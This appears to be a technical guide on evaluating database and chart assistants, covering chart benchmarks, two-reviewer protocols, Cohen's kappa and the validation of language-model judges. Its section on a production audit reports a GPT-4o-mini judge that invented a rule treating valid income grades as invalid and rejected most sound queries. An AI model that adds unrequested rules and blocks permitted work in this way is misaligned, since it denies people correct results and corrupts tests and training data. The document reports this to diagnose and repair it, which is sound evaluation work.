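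The benchmark compares each chart with a single reference, so a system can lose points for a different but reasonable choice, such as another range of years. The similarity of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the plotted values are wrong. Part of the loss also comes from preparing the data. On the charts from scientific papers, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 0.86 when the data were ready to plot and 0.73 when it had to transform them first. An analytics assistant that does its calculations in SQL is closer to the easier case, as long as the query is right.

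*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chart can look good even when its numbers are wrong. The researchers had models find numbers in long documents, calculate new ones from them and draw a chart, and scored each step separately. On business reports averaging 218 pages, Gemini 3 Pro produced a chart 98% of the time, and the charts passed 74% of a judge's yes-or-no questions about the image. But the F1 score for the calculated numbers was only 0.45, and that score measures only whether the right numbers appear, not whether they have the right labels.

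These error rates don't apply to a database assistant, because plotting a result set is much easier than finding numbers in a 218-page report. The gap between the scores is still a good reason to check the data separately, since a judge that sees only the image usually can't tell whether a plausible bar has the right height.

### How well models judge an image of a chart

Many benchmarks use a model to judge a chart's readability and design, usually from its image. In VisEval, three experts rated 100 charts, and the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the experts' average. Pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.78. An average of three ratings contains less random variation than a single rating and is easier to match, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the model is a better judge than an expert.

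The judge did so well partly because it received measurements along with the image. Without the results of the layout and scale checks, its correlation with the experts fell from 0.84 to 0.51. GPT-4V also misread whole numbers on the axes as decimals. Supplying the axis markings as text raised its accuracy in checking them from 92% to 99%. It often flagged correctly sorted charts as out of order, so Chen and colleagues told it to ignore data and sorting, which the program had already checked.

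For Text2Vis, Rahman and colleagues compared the judge's pass verdicts with people's on 236 questions. The average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. This may overstate how well the judge and people agree about the charts themselves, because a pass also depends on whether the code runs and the answer matches, which are easier to agree on.

When a model rates charts on a scale, its rating of an individual chart can be far from a person's. On the 648 test charts of *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings differed from human scores by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale. For fidelity, meaning how faithfully the chart represents its data, the average difference was 0.84. If a chart needs 3.5 to pass, an error of that size can pass a chart that people would give a 3 or fail one they would give a 4.

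*From Charts to Code* (2025) found that judges ranked charts in much the same order as people did but gave them higher scores. A team can therefore use such a judge to compare two versions of an assistant, but a score of 4 from the judge isn't good evidence that people would give the chart a 4. Newer models may be better calibrated, and a team should measure this for the judge it uses.

The answer to a specific yes-or-no question is easier to verify than a rating. *AIDABench* (2026) gives its judges one checklist for correctness and one for readability, and an item gets no credit if the judge can't confirm it from the chart. The final score is a weighted average of the shares of items satisfied on each list, with a weight of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for readability. This average can hide a serious mistake. If a chart meets four of five correctness items and every readability item, it scores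 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, even if the failed item is the North's sales figure. A chart from an analytics assistant should fail if any value is wrong, whatever its other scores.

A model can read $300 and $60 correctly off the shortened bars without noticing that the axis is misleading. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) therefore tests Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 separately on reading charts and on identifying deceptive design. Test results also depend on the prompt. According to *The Perils of Chart Deception*, prompts in earlier research often hinted that something was misleading, which makes detection easier than in normal use.

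To test a judge, a team can make pairs of bar charts that differ only in where the axis starts, such as sales by region with an axis starting at $0 and at $50, and show the judge each chart separately with the same prompt. The judge should flag only the second chart. Adding a line chart whose axis reasonably starts above zero shows whether the judge is applying the rule for bar charts to every chart.

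### What a program can check and what people must judge

A program can detect that a bar chart's axis starts at $50 by reading the specification or the SVG file, so this check doesn't need a judge. Programs that check charts against such rules are called linters, after similar tools for code. Chen and colleagues mention one by McNutt and Kindlmann for charts made with Matplotlib. A linter gives the same result every time and can report which rule the chart broke.

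For each of the five checks, a program can do part of the work:

| Check | What a program can establish | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | The code runs and the image contains a chart | Almost nothing |
| Values | Every value has the right size, label and color | Whether to combine small categories into "other" |
| Fit to the request | The chart has the requested type and sort order, and dates are in sequence | Which type is best if the request doesn't name one |
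| Readability | Text doesn't overlap, run off the edge or blend into the background | Whether the main point is easy to see |
| Misleading design | Bars start at zero, no axis is inverted, and a second axis triggers a review | Whether the chart as a whole gives a false impression |

If the assistant always uses the same charting software, building some of these rules into the software is better than testing for violations. For example, the team can make every bar chart start at zero regardless of the model's output. The team then only has to test that the setting works, including for negative values.

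The questions in the last column are harder to automate because the answers depend on what the reader wants to know. Suppose monthly sales fell from $90,000 to $50,000 over two years and then recovered to $60,000 in the last quarter. A chart of only the last quarter shows steady growth. That chart is right for someone who asked about the last quarter, but it would mislead someone who asked how the business is doing. No rule about axes or labels would detect this problem, because the values are correct and the axis starts at zero.

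## Review by people

Automatic checks can't reliably grade some answers, such as those to questions without a gold query and those that differ from the gold result but may still be acceptable. According to Databricks, when Genie marks answers for manual review, the test run gets an accuracy figure only after someone has graded them. A team also needs people to grade answers so that it can test a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

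People miss many errors in AI-written queries and analyses, even when they expect mistakes, so how much a team can trust its reviews depends partly on how it organizes them.

### A protocol for two reviewers

Each answer needs one reviewer who knows the data and one who reads SQL. Someone who works with the tables every day is more likely to notice that a query uses an outdated one, while a SQL expert is more likely to spot a join that repeats rows. Each of them works alone, in this order:

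1. Read the question and the company's definitions, and write down what a right answer needs: the columns, which rows count and, if possible, a rough size.
2. Look at the SQL and the result set, then record a verdict and a one-line reason.
3. Look at the gold result, if there is one, and revise the verdict if necessary. The team keeps both versions.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why reviewers should decide what answer they expect before reading the AI's explanation and code. An AI was asked how many different products bought in November were returned, but it counted units instead. One analyst looked through the data but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and so formed the same wrong expectation and accepted the answer.

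Reviewers should look at the gold result last because it may be wrong. Genie's review screen shows its result next to the gold one, so a team that wants independent verdicts should export the answers to a spreadsheet before reviewing them. Genie stops displaying the results after a week, although it keeps the SQL. The "Update ground truth" button replaces the gold answer with Genie's, so both reviewers should agree before anyone presses it.

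The reviewers shouldn't know which system or version gave an answer, whether it passed the automatic comparison, or what the other reviewer decided. It also helps to hide the assistant's written summary until they have judged the result, because a wrong answer comes in "the same assured prose as a right one" (*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*). They can then check the summary against the result set.

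Four verdicts are enough. For "how many customers ordered in each region?", where the right answer is North 2 and South 1, the criteria could be:

| Verdict | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right values under the company's definitions, in a usable form | North 2, South 1, with an extra column for sales |
| Defensible | Right under another reasonable reading that no definition rules out | Leaves out a customer whose only order was cancelled |
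| Wrong | At least one value is wrong under every reasonable reading | North 3, South 1 |
| Can't judge | The question, data or definitions don't settle it | Two customer numbers may belong to the same person |

Before the real review, both people should grade a practice batch and discuss where they differ. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) used this method for a related task, marking the important words in database questions. Its two annotators worked through batches of 25 and needed three rounds before their labels settled.

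The two people then discuss each disagreement, and a third person decides if they can't agree. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used a similar procedure to check 240 questions from the Spider benchmark. Two researchers answered separately and then discussed their differences. If a question was ambiguous, they kept Spider's original gold query. They corrected 61 of the 240 and wrote down the reason for each change.

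### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The original verdicts, before any discussion, show how consistently the reviewers apply the criteria. Suppose they grade 200 answers, with Correct and Defensible counting as a pass:

| | Reviewer B: pass | Reviewer B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: pass** | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| **Reviewer A: fail** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

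They agree on 180 of 200 answers, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. But each of them passes 90% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. The agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieve:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

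A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When most answers are right, raw agreement can be high even if the reviewers rarely agree on which answers are wrong. In the table, at least one reviewer failed 30 answers, but both failed only 10. If reviewer A had passed all 200 answers without reading them, A and B would still agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0. Kappa would be 0.80 at the same 90% agreement if both reviewers had passed 90 answers, both had failed another 90, and they had disagreed on the remaining 20.

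Kappa depends heavily on the share of failures, so a team should report the whole table with it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 for these 200 answers.

A low kappa often means that the criteria are vague. Ipeirotis and Zheng had two analysts code recordings of people working with databases, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic. On the same recordings, alpha was 0.99 for signs of frustration but only 0.20 for signs of hesitation. Ipeirotis and Zheng drew no conclusions from categories with an alpha below 0.667, a conventional minimum.

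A high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, since two reviewers can make the same mistake, as BIRD's annotators did when they relied on the same faulty documentation.

### What reviewers catch and miss

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs Python. In 39 of the 52 reviews, the analysis contained an error. According to the study's record of each review, the analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of those 39 (72%). They also suspected a problem in six of the 13 reviews of correct analyses, although they may have later dismissed their suspicions.

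The conditions for review were better than in most offices. The analysts knew the AI might be wrong, had just seen an example of an error in the tutorial, and could open the original data, the intermediate tables and the code. But they hadn't seen the datasets before.

Five of six analysts noticed a problem when the AI misread a column of hotel rankings but stated its assumption about what the column meant. Three of six noticed a problem when it compared the lowest air fares instead of the average ones. The groups were tiny, but Gu and colleagues also observed that people often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions clearly.

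If two reviewers each miss 28% of the errors, and their misses are independent, together they will miss about 8% (0.28 × 0.28). In practice, each reviewer is more likely to miss an error that the other missed, so together they will miss more than 8%. Choosing reviewers with different expertise should help.

Knowing SQL doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch the assistant's mistakes. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's comparison of SQL users, the group with the assistant could read and edit every generated query but got 46% of the questions right, compared with 64% for the group writing queries by hand. Each group had ten people, so the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that checking the assistant's SQL made people more accurate than writing their own.

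Their satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether they were right. People using the assistant made positive remarks during 23 tasks and got 10 of those tasks wrong. In the other group, 65% of tasks with a positive remark were correct, compared with 67% of those without one. Confusion was more informative. The assistant's users got 31% of tasks right when they expressed confusion and 67% when they didn't. Only four of these users had usable recordings, so this is weak evidence, but a reviewer's "looks good" is little reason to trust the verdict.

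In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 16 people debug complex queries with more recent models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each query contained a deliberate error. Participants finished 32 of 43 tasks, but only 23 of the 32 repairs were correct. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the query, and only 1.3 minutes verifying a repair. They still reported high trust in the model's responses.

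GPT-5.4 working alone repaired 90–100% of the queries in one test setting, so the participants often did worse than the model they were using. Half of the participants were beginners. Participants also often gave the model only the SQL, without the task or the schema, sometimes because they wanted a hint and not a solution. The result shows that a person's approval doesn't guarantee that a repaired query is correct, but it doesn't show that human review is useless.

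### What to show the reviewers

Explanations and diagrams seem as if they should make errors easier to find, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, 26 people repaired wrong queries by older models with four kinds of help:

| Help | Repaired correctly | Average time per successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| SQL and its result only | 55% | 110 seconds |
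| Step-by-step explanation with intermediate results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue with the system | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On hard queries, people succeeded only 30% of the time on average. Since every query was wrong, they didn't even have to decide whether there was an error.

Explanations may work better when they are linked to the question. *SQLucid* (2024) describes an interface that shows which words of the question correspond to which part of the query, displays intermediate results and lets users edit the explanation. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, the 30 users in the developers' own test completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% for a step-by-step tool and 56% for a dialogue tool.

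*Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) reports an even larger gain, but most of it came from preventing SQL errors. Twelve Adobe employees wrote pairs of questions and queries in five-minute sessions. When they used ChatGPT, whose suggestions they often accepted unchanged, 73% of the pairs were correct. When they used a tool that explained each query step by step and highlighted mismatches with the question, 96% were correct. But the tool supplied only queries that were sure to run, which eliminated the SQL errors found in 18.7% of the ChatGPT pairs. The explanations could account only for the smaller drop in pairs whose question and query didn't match, from 8.3% to 4.4%.

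A reviewer who can't read SQL can still judge a query by its output on a tiny database. Zhong and colleagues give the example of finding the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One incorrect query combines the first names of cat owners and dog owners. In a database where Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, it returns "Alice", and the reviewer can see that this is wrong because neither student has both pets.

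In one study, 11 students who had never used SQL checked queries by looking at their results. For each question, a program ran an AI model's candidate queries on a database of about eight rows, and the students picked the output they thought was right. They chose correctly 72% of the time. Combining their choices with the model's own ranking of the queries selected the right query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for the model alone. This matched the accuracy of the experts who originally annotated the Spider dataset. The method can't find the right query if it isn't among the candidates, and some students struggled with unclear questions, such as how many friends Kyle has when there are two Kyles.

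Another quick check is to compare the answer with a known total. In the small customer database, sales of $300 in the North and $60 in the South should add up to the $360 in the orders table. If a join repeated some orders, the sum would be higher. But an answer can have the right total and still be wrong, for example if the regions are swapped. A finance manager in Gu and colleagues' study wanted to see whether a table's percentages added up to 100%. The percentages added up across the languages within each genre, but the task called for them to add up across the genres within each language, and the manager didn't notice the error.

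A reviewer who knows the data probably benefits most from a short restatement of the query, its result on a tiny database and a known total. The restatement should mention details that matter, such as "counts each customer once and includes cancelled orders". A SQL expert needs the query itself and a way to run parts of it, because intermediate results can show where the number of rows suddenly grows.

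### Ratings and review requests from users

Genie shows the question "Is this correct?" under each answer, with the choices "Yes", "Fix it" and "Request review". Databricks describes "Yes" as confirming that the response "appears accurate". That wording is fair, because a user who doesn't know the right number can only judge whether the answer looks plausible.

Clear presentation can be enough for people to approve a chart. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of charts made them with ChatGPT. One participant called a chart "very understandable" and reported high trust, although this person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data in the whole study. People also tend not to check results that confirm what they already believe, according to earlier research on AI search cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026).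 A manager who expects sales to rise may therefore be quick to approve a chart that shows them rising.

The share of positive ratings also depends on which users respond. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and users notice half of the 200 wrong ones. If 10% of the users who believe their answer click "Yes", there are 90 positive ratings, ten of them for wrong answers. If 10% of the users who notice an error click "Fix it", there are ten negative ratings, and 90% of all ratings are positive. If 30% of them click it instead, there are 30 negative ratings and the positive share falls to 75%, although the assistant's accuracy is still 80%.

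Negative ratings are more useful than positive ones because each marks a specific answer that someone doubts. Ratings alone don't change Genie's behavior, so a person has to read them and decide what to fix.

Users can also ask an expert to check a query. *Building Confidence in Your Genie Space with Benchmarks and Ask for Review*, by Sun and Tomlinson, describes how this works in Genie. The user clicks the request button and can add a comment. An administrator looks at the question, the SQL and the comment, then confirms or corrects the query, and Genie notifies the user. In the current version, managers can read the whole conversation only if its setting allows it. In a private conversation, they see the user's questions but not the full exchange or the results.

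Review on request is useful to someone about to present a number to the board. It can't measure the tool's accuracy, though, because people ask for a review when they already have doubts.

### How long a review takes

Students in Zhong and colleagues' study needed one to two hours for 30 questions, or two to four minutes each. Participants in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study took about seven minutes per question to get an answer from the assistant and check it. Analysts in Gu and colleagues' study had about 40 minutes for two or three unfamiliar analyses, including time to explain their thinking. For reviewers who know the data, six minutes per answer is a reasonable assumption.

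With 200 answers and two reviewers, that comes to:

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practice batch | 25 answers × 2 people × 6 minutes | 5 |
| Independent verdicts | 200 answers × 2 people × 6 minutes | 40 |
| Discussing disagreements | 20 answers × 2 people × 10 minutes | 7 |
| **Total** | | **52** |

Each reviewer therefore needs more than three working days. The total would be about 29 hours at three minutes per answer and about 119 hours at 15 minutes. Grouping the questions by table should save time, because people spend much of their time understanding the task and the data.

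The team can save more time by reviewing only the answers that don't match the gold result in the automatic comparison, plus a random sample of those that do. If 140 of the 200 answers match, the reviewers could grade the other 60 and 20 of the matches, which takes 16 hours instead of 40. Even if they find no mistakes in those 20, as many as 14% of the matching answers could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A team that needs a lower limit has to review a larger sample.

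## Grading by a language model

Under the protocol for human review, two people need about 52 hours to grade 200 answers. In *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o graded 1,534 answers in under 20 minutes for about $6. Many teams therefore use a language model to grade answers instead. In published tests, agreement between model and human graders ranges from nearly perfect to barely above chance, so a team needs to know how often its model grader is wrong.

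### What the judge receives and returns

A judge's grading prompt contains the user's question and the assistant's answer, as SQL, result rows or both. It can also include the schema, the company's definitions, the gold query and the gold result. The judge returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. For "how many customers ordered in each region?", it might receive the query with `COUNT(*)` and its result, North 3 and South 1. A good judge would reject this and explain that the query counts orders instead of customers.

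Unlike a program that compares result sets, a judge can ignore harmless differences that nobody anticipated, such as "yes" instead of 1. It also doesn't need an exact reference, so it can grade a written report or an answer to an open-ended question.

Databricks uses a language model as a judge to test Genie's Agent mode, in which Genie reasons in several steps and can write a text report. The test's author can add an "evaluation note" to each question, and the judge rates an answer Good if it satisfies the note. The judge can check an answer against a specific note, such as "must report two customers in the North and one in the South", but a vague note such as "should be accurate" leaves the judge to decide for itself whether the answer is right.

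The test for Microsoft's Fabric data agent also uses a grading prompt, and it reports each answer as true, false or unclear. Teams can replace the prompt with their own, which receives the question, the expected answer and the actual answer. With the sample prompt in the documentation, the model judges only whether the two answers are "equivalent". That wording doesn't specify whether $46,117 matches $46,117.30, so a team should add its own rules for rounding, units and extra information.

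Researchers have also started to use language-model judges instead of strict matching. In *Iteration Without Elaboration*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each system's answer with the gold answer. They argue that any remaining bias affects all systems equally because they share a judge, but a judge's mistakes can depend on the form of an answer, which differs between systems. Their own system, for example, has a final step that can turn a list of rows into an explicit yes or no. The best four systems on one benchmark were within 1.2 percentage points of each other, so a small difference in how often the judge misgrades each system could change their order. They also tell the judge in its prompt that order doesn't matter, so it might accept a ranking in the wrong order.

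### What the gold query adds

FLEX, published at a conference in 2025, was an early judge designed for SQL. It first compares the generated query's results with the gold query's, then gives GPT-4o one of two prompts. If the results match, it has GPT-4o look for faulty logic that happens to give the right result, such as mishandling of ties or missing values. If they differ, it has GPT-4o assess whether the difference is acceptable, whether the question has several readings, and whether the gold query is wrong. Both prompts include the gold query, but only the second includes the results.

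Kim and colleagues tested it on 200 answers from BIRD, half of which matched the gold result. Three SQL experts graded the answers and settled their differences by discussion:

| Grader | Cohen's kappa with the experts | Right verdicts on 100 matching answers | Right verdicts on 100 non-matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 0.62 | 79 | 83 |
| FLEX | 0.87 | 88 | 99 |
| FLEX, always with results | 0.81 | 82 | 99 |
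| FLEX, without the gold query and its result | 0.29 | 72 | 56 |

Leaving out matching results helped, apparently because they made GPT-4o less likely to notice faulty logic. Without the gold query and its result, the judge was much worse than a simple comparison of results. Removing the written criteria lowered kappa to 0.74. Kim and colleagues compared these versions on the same 200 answers, so the best version's kappa of 0.87 is probably a little too high.

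FLEX did much worse on another set of answers. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 585 answers to questions from BIRD and Spider. Its kappa was 0.57 with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 with DeepSeek-R1, although all three models are newer than the GPT-4o version used in the original test.

Pei and colleagues use the gold query differently in their method, ROSE. If the results differ, a first call grades the answer without the gold query. If it accepts the answer, a second call receives the gold query and looks for reasons to overturn the verdict. With o3, ROSE reached a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the first call alone. The gold query therefore improves the grading without the judge having to treat it as correct. The 0.80 may overstate agreement in ordinary use, because the 585 answers include only those on which two experts independently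 agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases.

When the judge disagrees with the experts, the judge may be right. ROSE with o3 disagreed with the experts on 29 of the 322 BIRD answers and was stricter in 26 of those cases. In about half of the 29, it rejected a query that returned the right result only because of the data currently in the database, such as one that counts loans when the question asks for accounts. That query would return the wrong count on a test database in which one account has two loans, so the judge was arguably right to reject it.

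The choice of grader can change a score by more than 30 percentage points. On a 500-question subset of BIRD, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by ROSE. Pei and colleagues examined four systems and found that faulty gold queries and ambiguous questions accounted for more than half of the disagreements between the two measures.

### A production judge that rejected most of the good queries

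*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a judge in real use. It examined a company's system for producing test questions, with SQL answers, about a table of 604,146 telecom customers. Several models wrote the SQL, and GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each query was faithful to its question. The judge received the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, but no gold query. Its verdicts affected the company's tests and the training data for the company's own models.

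The audit began because analysts kept finding reasonable queries among the ones the judge had rejected. Two of the researchers then graded 234 queries, most of them from the judge's rejections:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound query** | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| **Unsound query** | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| **Total** | 50 | 184 | 234 |

The judge rejected 77% of the sound queries and accepted 14% of the unsound ones. It agreed with the researchers on 80 of the 234 queries (44 sound and 36 unsound), so the observed agreement is 0.342. The agreement expected by chance is (192/234) × (50/234) + (42/234) × (184/234) = 0.316. Kappa is therefore (0.342 − 0.316) / (1 − 0.316), or about 0.04, which means the judge's verdicts were almost no help in telling the sound queries from the unsound ones.

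On 200 other queries, which Liu and colleagues describe as a random sample, the same judge had a kappa of 0.42. Kappa was lower on the first sample mainly because that sample came largely from the judge's rejections, so it contained many of the judge's false alarms and few of the sound queries it rightly accepted. Adding 1,000 rightly accepted sound queries to the table would raise kappa from 0.04 to 0.28, although the judge would still have made the same 154 mistakes. The 0.42 is the better guide to everyday performance, because the 0.04 comes from cases that people had reason to check.

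An independent annotator who didn't know the earlier verdicts regraded all 234 queries and agreed with the researchers at a kappa of 0.85, so the low score is unlikely to come from unusual grading by the researchers.

### The rule that the judge invented

Most of the false alarms had the same cause. One column stores an income grade, with the values A to E, z and NULL. E and z are valid codes in the company's data. When such values appeared among the ten result rows, the judge rejected the query for including "invalid grades", although nothing in the question excluded them. The judge apparently treated only A to D as valid.

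Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false alarms (66%) to this mistake. The share is approximate because the second coder, GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with their classification (kappa = 0.47). GPT-4o-mini was also the model whose mistakes they were classifying.

Removing the result rows from the prompt eliminated nearly all of these false alarms and raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.37. The judge then rejected only 7% of the sound queries, but it accepted 60% of the unsound ones, up from 14%. Three other changes to the prompt, including asking the judge to reason step by step and defining "unfaithful", had a similar effect but raised kappa less.

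The result rows weren't harmful in themselves. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the prompts of two stronger judges, kappa fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.67 and from 0.71 to 0.64, though both drops are within the margin of error. It may be better to keep the rows and tell the judge which values are valid. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) describes a judge whose prompt lists such local rules, for example that a filter for active customers is acceptable even if the question doesn't mention it.

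### Stronger judges and combinations of judges

Changing the model helped much more than changing the prompt. With the production prompt, the four judges compared as follows:

| Judge | Kappa, 234 contested queries | Kappa, 200 other queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30.00 |
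| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |

The first column is biased against GPT-4o-mini because its rejections determined which queries were in the sample. Choosing queries based on another judge's rejections would have exposed that judge's weaknesses instead. But GPT-4o-mini also ranked last on the other 200 queries, so it was very probably the weakest of the four.

The values of 0.93 and 0.94 may also depend on how the 200 queries were chosen. Qwen rejected exactly 40 of them, or 20%, but only about 10% of the whole pool. A random sample would hardly ever differ that much, so someone probably selected the queries partly by Qwen's verdict. The values could be somewhat different in a sample with the usual share of unsound queries.

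Qwen is inexpensive because the company can run it on its own hardware. The researchers compared it with Opus by grading 96 queries on which the two models disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Opus on 39, which isn't a statistically significant difference. The company now uses Qwen for routine grading, mainly because of the cost.

Combining GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini gave worse verdicts than using GPT-5.4-mini alone, which had a kappa of 0.63. Rejecting a query when either judge did added all of GPT-4o-mini's false alarms, and kappa fell to 0.07. Rejecting a query only when both did lost some of GPT-5.4-mini's correct rejections, and kappa was 0.57. The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them, so including GPT-4o-mini mostly added mistakes.

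GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen were more evenly matched, splitting their 19 disagreements 12 to 7. Liu and colleagues therefore combined these two with Opus and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Kappa was 0.79 on the 89.7% of queries where they did, and people graded the other 10.3%. Most of the gain comes from not grading the hard cases. When the three judges decided every query by majority vote, kappa was 0.73, hardly better than Qwen alone.

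Requiring all three judges to agree costs about $31 per 1,000 queries, plus the human grading, and doesn't catch a mistake that all three make. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a fourth judge raised kappa to 0.83, but all four agreed on only 29% of the queries, so people would have had to grade the other 71%.

### What the judges found in BIRD

Liu and colleagues also ran the four judges on the gold queries for BIRD's financial database. At least one judge flagged 65 of the 106 queries. The researchers examined these 65 and found 27 wrong gold queries, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. One gold query filters for 20 August 1997 although the question is about 2 September 1998. Another returns the youngest person instead of the oldest.

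The 27 wrong queries are 25.5% of the 106 items. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of them, or 21.7% of all items. With the ambiguous questions included, 43 items (41%) had some problem, which is closer to the 52.8% that Jin and Zhu's team found in a sample from all of BIRD's databases.

Qwen flagged 85% of the 27 wrong queries, Opus 70% and GPT-4o-mini 48%. These percentages are upper limits on the share of all errors each judge found, because nobody examined the 41 queries that no judge flagged. Still, reviewing 65 queries to find 27 errors is an efficient use of an expert's time, so a judge can help decide which queries people should check even if its verdicts aren't reliable enough to use alone.

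The judges also behaved differently on the telecom database than on BIRD. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 4.7% of the sound telecom queries, and Opus wrongly rejected 1.6%. On BIRD, their false alarms made up 17.0% and 7.5% of all 106 queries, so their rates among the sound queries were higher still. A common false alarm on BIRD was rejecting a query because it didn't first check that a value, such as a year, existed in the database. Good results on one database therefore don't show that a judge will work well on another.

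### Why another judge reached 97% agreement

Some reports make judges look almost perfect. Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTNLQ*, built an assistant at JPMorganChase and graded it with GPT-4o. They report over 97% agreement between the judge and people. The counts show 104 of 106 verdicts in agreement on one BIRD database and 127 of 129 on another, with a kappa of about 0.96 for both. The comparison with the other two judges shows how different the tests were:

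| | AgentNLQ's judge | FLEX | Production judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | All 235 questions on two databases | 200 answers, half matching the gold result | 234 queries, mostly the judge's rejections |
| Task | Compare two result tables | Decide whether a query answers the question | Decide whether a query answers the question |
| Gold answer | Gold result | Gold query, and the result if it differs | None |
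| Judge model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Kappa | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Much of AgentNLQ's high agreement probably comes from its judge having an easier task. The judge receives the generated and gold result tables, without the question or the SQL, and decides whether the generated table contains the gold answer. Seeing that one table has 72 where the other has 71 is much easier than noticing that a query counts orders instead of customers.

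The other differences can matter as much. For the production judge, changing the sample raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.42, and changing the model raised it from 0.04 to 0.72. For FLEX, removing the gold query and its result lowered kappa from 0.87 to 0.29. No study varied all of these factors separately, so how much of the gap each one explains is unknown.

The human check in *AGENTNLQ* was also easier for the judge to pass. One person per database reviewed the judge's verdicts and marked the ones that seemed wrong, and people are more likely to agree with a verdict they can see. The independent annotator in the production audit didn't know the judge's verdicts.

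High agreement between the judge and the reviewers shows that they apply the same comparison to the same gold result. It doesn't show that the assistant's answers are right, because the gold result may be wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues found that several gold queries in a third BIRD database ignored the supplied definition of total price. Correcting for this raised the assistant's score there from 65.6% to 71.9%. The comparison is also lenient, because an answer counts as correct if it contains the gold values along with others. If the right average order value is $100, an answer that lists $100 and $112.50 without explanation could pass.

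### Validating a judge before using its score

A published kappa is therefore a weak guide to how a judge will perform on a company's own data. The team can measure that directly:

1. Draw about 200 of the assistant's answers at random.
2. Have two people grade them by the protocol for human review, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Improve the grading prompt on a separate batch of answers, so that the 200 remain a fair test.
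4. Write down the exact model version, prompt and settings, then run the judge on the 200 answers.
5. Count the right answers that it rejects and the wrong answers that it accepts, and report the two rates separately.
6. Read the judge's reasons for every disagreement, and look for a rule that keeps appearing although nobody wrote it.
7. Run the judge again on the same answers and count how many verdicts change.

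If the assistant is good, few of the 200 answers will be wrong. If the judge accepts three of 20 wrong answers, the true rate at which it accepts wrong answers could be from about 5% to 36%. The team can add deliberately broken gold queries, such as one with its `DISTINCT` removed, to see which kinds of mistakes the judge misses. It should report the results for these queries separately, since planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the assistant's own.

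The two rates show how far the judge distorts the score. Let a be the assistant's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge rejects and u the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is:

m = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × u

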